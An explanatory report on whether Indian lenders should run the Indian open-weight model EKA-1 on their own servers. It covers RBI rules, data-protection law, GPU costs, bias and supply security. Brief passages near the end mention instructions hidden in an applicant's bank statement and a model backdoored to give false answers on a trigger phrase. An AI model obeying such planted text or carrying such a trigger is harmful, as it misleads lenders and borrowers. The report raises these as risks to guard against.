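The RBI's 2023 directions on outsourcing IT services apply when another company runs important technology for a lender. The lender remains responsible to its customers, needs a plan for leaving the supplier, and must secure audit rights for itself and the RBI. If Pennant ran EKA-1 for Bajaj Finance, these directions would probably apply. If Bajaj Finance ran the downloaded weights with its own staff, it would not be buying a service from Soket. Swaminathan J, who has served as a deputy governor of the RBI, argued in Business Standard's *Making outsourcing work* (2026) that outsourcing strengthens banking only when banks manage its risks well.

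The RBI's 2025 directions on digital lending cover loans that customers get largely through apps and websites. Lenders must store the data from these loans on servers in India. If they have it processed abroad, they must bring it back and have the foreign copies deleted within 24 hours. This limit would apply if a lender sent a borrower's bank statements to an American model on a server in Singapore, but not if the same model ran on a server in Mumbai.

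The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers personal data in every industry. A lender needs the customer's consent, or another ground that the Act recognises, to process personal data, and it stays responsible when another company processes the data on its behalf. Poor security can lead to a penalty of up to ₹250 crore (about $27 million). The government published detailed Rules in November 2025 and gave businesses 18 months to prepare, so most of the duties are due to start in May 2027. The Act generally allows transfers abroad, but the government can restrict transfers to any country it names.

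The Act also requires businesses to erase personal data they no longer need, unless they must keep it under another law. A lender can easily delete a bank statement from a database, but if it has fine-tuned a model on the statement, traces may remain in the parameters, and there is no reliable way to remove one customer's data from them. Taking out names and account numbers before fine-tuning reduces the problem. The lender would need to do this whether it used EKA-1 or Google's Gemma.

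### What does the RBI recommend?

The RBI issued guidance on model risk on 3 December 2026, two days after Soket released EKA-1's weights. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), under the guidance lenders should validate an outside provider's model themselves, even if the provider has certified it, and people should be able to override the model or switch it off. The RBI said it might add further requirements for AI but gave no timetable. Suryaa News (2026), a Telugu-language outlet, also reported that the RBI had finalised the guidance.

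The June draft, Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), gives an idea of the work involved, although the RBI may have changed some details after the public consultation. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) took comments on it until 24 July. The draft's definition of a model is so broad that it includes a spreadsheet that a lender uses to set interest rates, so EKA-1 would certainly count if it prepared credit assessments. Under the draft, a lender that used it for Gopal's loan should:

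- list EKA-1 in an inventory of models and keep the entry for at least ten years after retiring it
- have people who did not build it, and do not own or use it, check that it suits the task
- get approval from the board's risk committee if the use is high-risk
- assess every change in advance, and repeat the checks and approval after a major one
- have a fallback, such as processing applications by hand
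- tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them switch to a person.

Soket plans to finish EKA-1's reinforcement learning, which would probably count as a major change. A lender that deployed the December version might therefore have to go through validation and approval twice.

Most of the draft's instructions use "should", and binding directions override it where the two conflict. But the RBI also supervises lenders, so a lender that ignored the guidance could expect to be asked why.

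The amount of regulatory work should depend on how a lender uses the model. Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the RBI, said at a conference in September that a tool that summarises an internal document should not face the same treatment as a system that approves credit by itself (Business Standard, *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks*, 2026). A lender could therefore start with summaries for its own staff, with fairly little regulatory work.

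In July 2026, the RBI also proposed rules for managing data. ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026) reports that the draft would require a board-level data committee and cover sharing data with other companies. Lenders would have to appoint owners, stewards and custodians for their data, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026). Managing data this way would also help lenders use AI, since a model can't give a reliable answer about a borrower whose income differs between two databases.

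Official support for Indian models comes from a committee that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) set up in December 2024 under Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay. The RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) made 26 recommendations, including that each lender's board approve an AI policy and that Indian models be developed specifically for finance. Reuters' *India cenbank committee recommends AI framework for finance sector* (2025) reported that the committee wanted a fund to encourage such models. The proposals on Indian models are meant to help companies build them and do not oblige lenders to use them.

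### What does it take to run EKA-1 on-premises?

EKA-1 fits on a single data-centre GPU. Its parameters take up about 53 GB at two bytes each, which leaves about 27 GB of an 80 GB GPU for the texts the model is working on. Soket AI reports that a conversation of 65,536 tokens takes 0.26 GiB (0.28 GB), so about 98 of them would fit at once. The inference runtime also needs memory, and if it takes a tenth of the GPU's total, or 8 GB, about 70 conversations fit.

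The number of GPUs a lender needs depends on how many applications it handles. If each application takes 94 seconds of GPU time, which costs ₹4 at ₹153 an hour, one GPU running all year could process about 335,000 applications. Processing 50 million a year would take about 150 GPUs. A small housing lender could manage with one GPU and a spare. Bajaj Finance would need about 19 servers with eight GPUs each, and more to cope with busy hours.

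Renting one H100 at that price for a year would cost about ₹13 lakh ($14,000), but the data would then be on another company's machine. To run EKA-1 on-premises, the lender has to buy the GPUs and servers and pay for electricity, cooling and staff.

The installation is fairly simple. An engineer downloads the weights and tokenizer, checks that the files match the ones Soket published, installs a runtime such as vLLM and connects it to the lender's software. If the machine is air-gapped, someone has to carry in the files and every later update on a checked disk, so security fixes take longer to arrive. The engineer should also read any code that comes with the model, because code can open a network connection or copy files, while the weights are only numbers.

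### What does local operation protect?

A lender that runs a model locally keeps its loan files away from the model's developer and can decide when to change the model. The table compares five arrangements.

| Model and where it runs | Who could read the loan files | Who decides when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model on its developer's servers | The lender and the developer | The developer |
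| Indian model on its developer's servers | The lender and the developer | The developer |
| Downloaded model on rented servers | The lender and possibly the cloud company | The lender |
| EKA-1 on the lender's own machines | The lender | The lender |
| Gemma, Qwen or GPT-OSS on the lender's own machines | The lender | The lender |

The last two rows are the same. Google learns nothing about Gopal when a lender runs Gemma on an air-gapped server, and a foreign court can't order Google to hand over files it never received. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma takes up about 52 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it needs the same kind of GPU as EKA-1.

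In Pennant's press release, published by Business Standard, Rama Raju called for models that lenders can host themselves and set their own rules for. Any of these open models would meet both conditions. He also wanted the models to be "locally built", which needs a separate justification.

Running a model locally has another benefit. In its draft, the Reserve Bank of India warns lenders that a provider's updates can change how a model behaves. If a developer updates a model on its own servers, the lender's validation may no longer apply. A downloaded model stays the same until the lender replaces it.

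### Which problems remain?

Running a model on a private server does not make its answers correct. If EKA-1 misreads Gopal's salary, the mistake is just as harmful whether the model runs on Bajaj Finance's server or Soket's. "An institution may outsource the computation, but it cannot outsource the consequence," Rohit Jain told the September conference.

The model can also be biased. A lender could test for this by copying 1,000 old applications, changing only the applicants' names and comparing the results. If names common in one community led to worse assessments of the same income and credit history, the lender would have found bias. The test would miss some cases, because a postcode can also indicate an applicant's community. The RBI, in its draft, asks lenders to assess fairness and, if necessary, adjust or redesign the model.

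Employees can misuse a local system as well. Someone with access to its logs could read thousands of loan files, or have the model list all the wealthy customers in a district. The lender can limit access by job, record every query and delete logs it no longer needs.

An air gap doesn't keep out instructions that an applicant hides in a bank statement, because the lender itself brings the document inside. If the model can query a credit bureau, the machine running it needs at least one outside connection.

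A lender that runs a model locally also has to do work that a cloud company would otherwise do, such as installing security fixes and watching for intruders. A small lender with two or three IT specialists may do this worse than a large cloud company, so its data could be less safe even though the lender controls it.

### Could foreign developers stop publishing models?

Security of supply is probably the strongest national argument for an Indian model. A lender that builds its processes around open models will keep wanting better ones. Google or Alibaba could stop publishing weights, or their governments could restrict their release. The lender could keep using the version it had, but that version would fall further behind newer ones each year.

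S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, made a similar case when he unveiled EKA-1. Webindia123 reported that he expected the new models to strengthen India's "strategic autonomy" in AI. He also hoped that air-gapped models would help AI spread among Indian companies, where he said it "hasn't really taken off". Foreign open models can also help companies adopt AI in this way.

The danger of a sudden cut-off is limited. A lender that already has an Apache-licensed model can keep using it. Developers in several countries publish models, so they are unlikely to all stop at once. Soket may be the less dependable supplier, with 20 employees and no paying customers in early December.

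Soket also depends on imports. It trained EKA-1 on Nvidia GPUs and based much of the design on foreign research. If the United States restricted exports of these chips to India, Soket would struggle to train the much larger models it has planned. The GPUs already in Indian data centres would still work. A team that knows how to train a model from scratch could use them to produce new models for several years, while a team that had only downloaded models would have to learn how first. Having such a team does not make India fully independent, but it would make a cut-off much less damaging.

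Rohit Jain raised a different concern about supply. He said many institutions could come to depend on a few cloud and model providers, so a fault at one would spread quickly. This risk depends more on how many independent models lenders use than on which country the models come from. Another developer reduces it if only some lenders choose its model. But if most Indian lenders moved to EKA-1 and it misread a common Tamil abbreviation, they could all make the same mistake.

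### Who can answer questions about the training?

A lender may learn more about an Indian model because it can meet the people who trained it. That access has some value under the RBI's draft, under which a lender should examine the quality of the data and the credibility of the provider before using an outside model. The lender's contract should also give it audit rights, a way to exit, and enough technical documentation to validate the model.

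Someone who only downloads Gemma gets a licence, not a contract of this kind. Bajaj Finance could ask Soket to sign such a contract and to show Bajaj's engineers the training data. It has a fair chance of getting both because it is a shareholder and research partner. The argument is strongest for important decisions such as lending, where the RBI expects closer checks.

The contract and the developer's openness help the lender keep control of its data, but a foreign company could offer both. Nvidia, an American company, has described its Indian-language training text in more detail than Soket has.

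In the draft, the Reserve Bank of India also allows lenders to use models whose developers disclose little. It asks the lender to identify the resulting risks and limit them, for example by restricting how it uses the model. A lender could use Gemma to find dates in loan agreements but not to assess credit.

Some lenders might worry that a foreign developer has trained a model to give false answers when a prompt contains a certain phrase. An air gap would not prevent this, and ordinary tests could easily miss it. Access to the training data and a developer subject to Indian law would provide some reassurance. Lenders would still have to test an Indian model for this problem, because a disgruntled employee or a poisoned web page could also cause it.

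### Do language and skills favour an Indian model?

Bhattacharyya's committee saw language as a way to bring financial services to people who lack them. It suggested, for instance, that voice banking in regional languages could help customers who can't read. A foreign developer has little commercial reason to prioritize Bodo or Santali, but the Indian government can make those languages a condition of its support.

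EKA-1's tokenizer makes the largest Indian languages cheaper to process, but Gemma scored higher on both of Soket's Indian-language tests, so a lender may have to choose between cost and accuracy. Sarvam AI's tokenizer is almost as efficient as EKA-1's. Language is therefore a stronger reason to have Indian developers in general than to choose Soket in particular.

India's technology leaders have disagreed about whether the country needs to train large models. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys who led the creation of the Aadhaar identity system, argued in late 2024 that India should leave this to wealthy American companies and concentrate on applications, data and small models. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the AI search company Perplexity, disagreed in January 2025, saying that Indians should learn to train models as well as build on them. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister,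 opened the competition for Indian foundation models later that month.

For most lenders, Nilekani's advice is more useful. Pennant's engineers need to fine-tune, test and run models, which they can learn to do with Gemma. They don't need to know how to train a model on trillions of tokens.

Srinivas's argument makes more sense for the country than for a single bank. Any one bank can do without people who know how to pretrain a model, but if India has none, it can't replace a foreign model that becomes unavailable. Soket's final run used about $1 million of computing, a modest price for a government to pay for that experience. The Bajaj Finserv group is taking a middle course by investing in Soket while its research centre at IIT Bombay works on small models for finance.

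### Who could retrain the model?

A developer with the original data and training code can fix faults in a model that a lender would find hard to fix itself. If EKA-1 had learned American bankruptcy rules from translated web pages, for example, Soket could remove those pages and train its next model on the corrected data. It could also add Indian loan agreements from the start of pretraining. Bajaj Finance can ask Soket directly for such changes, while Google is unlikely to change Gemma for one Indian lender.

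But open weights already allow a lot of retraining. Anyone can train Gemma further on Indian text, as Nvidia did with its own 30-billion-parameter model, raising its scores on Indian-language exams. Fine-tuning on a few thousand correct examples may be enough to fix the model's errors about bankruptcy rules.

Bajaj Finance could not repeat EKA-1's training by itself, because Soket has not released the full training data. It would depend on Soket to repeat the training, and neither company has announced an agreement that would require Soket to do so.

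Lenders can also keep more than one model. A second set of weights takes about 53 GB of disk space, which costs very little. A lender could run EKA-1 every day, keep a tested copy of Gemma as the fallback the RBI asks for, and compare new versions of both on the same loan files. Most of the extra cost would be staff time to validate the second model.
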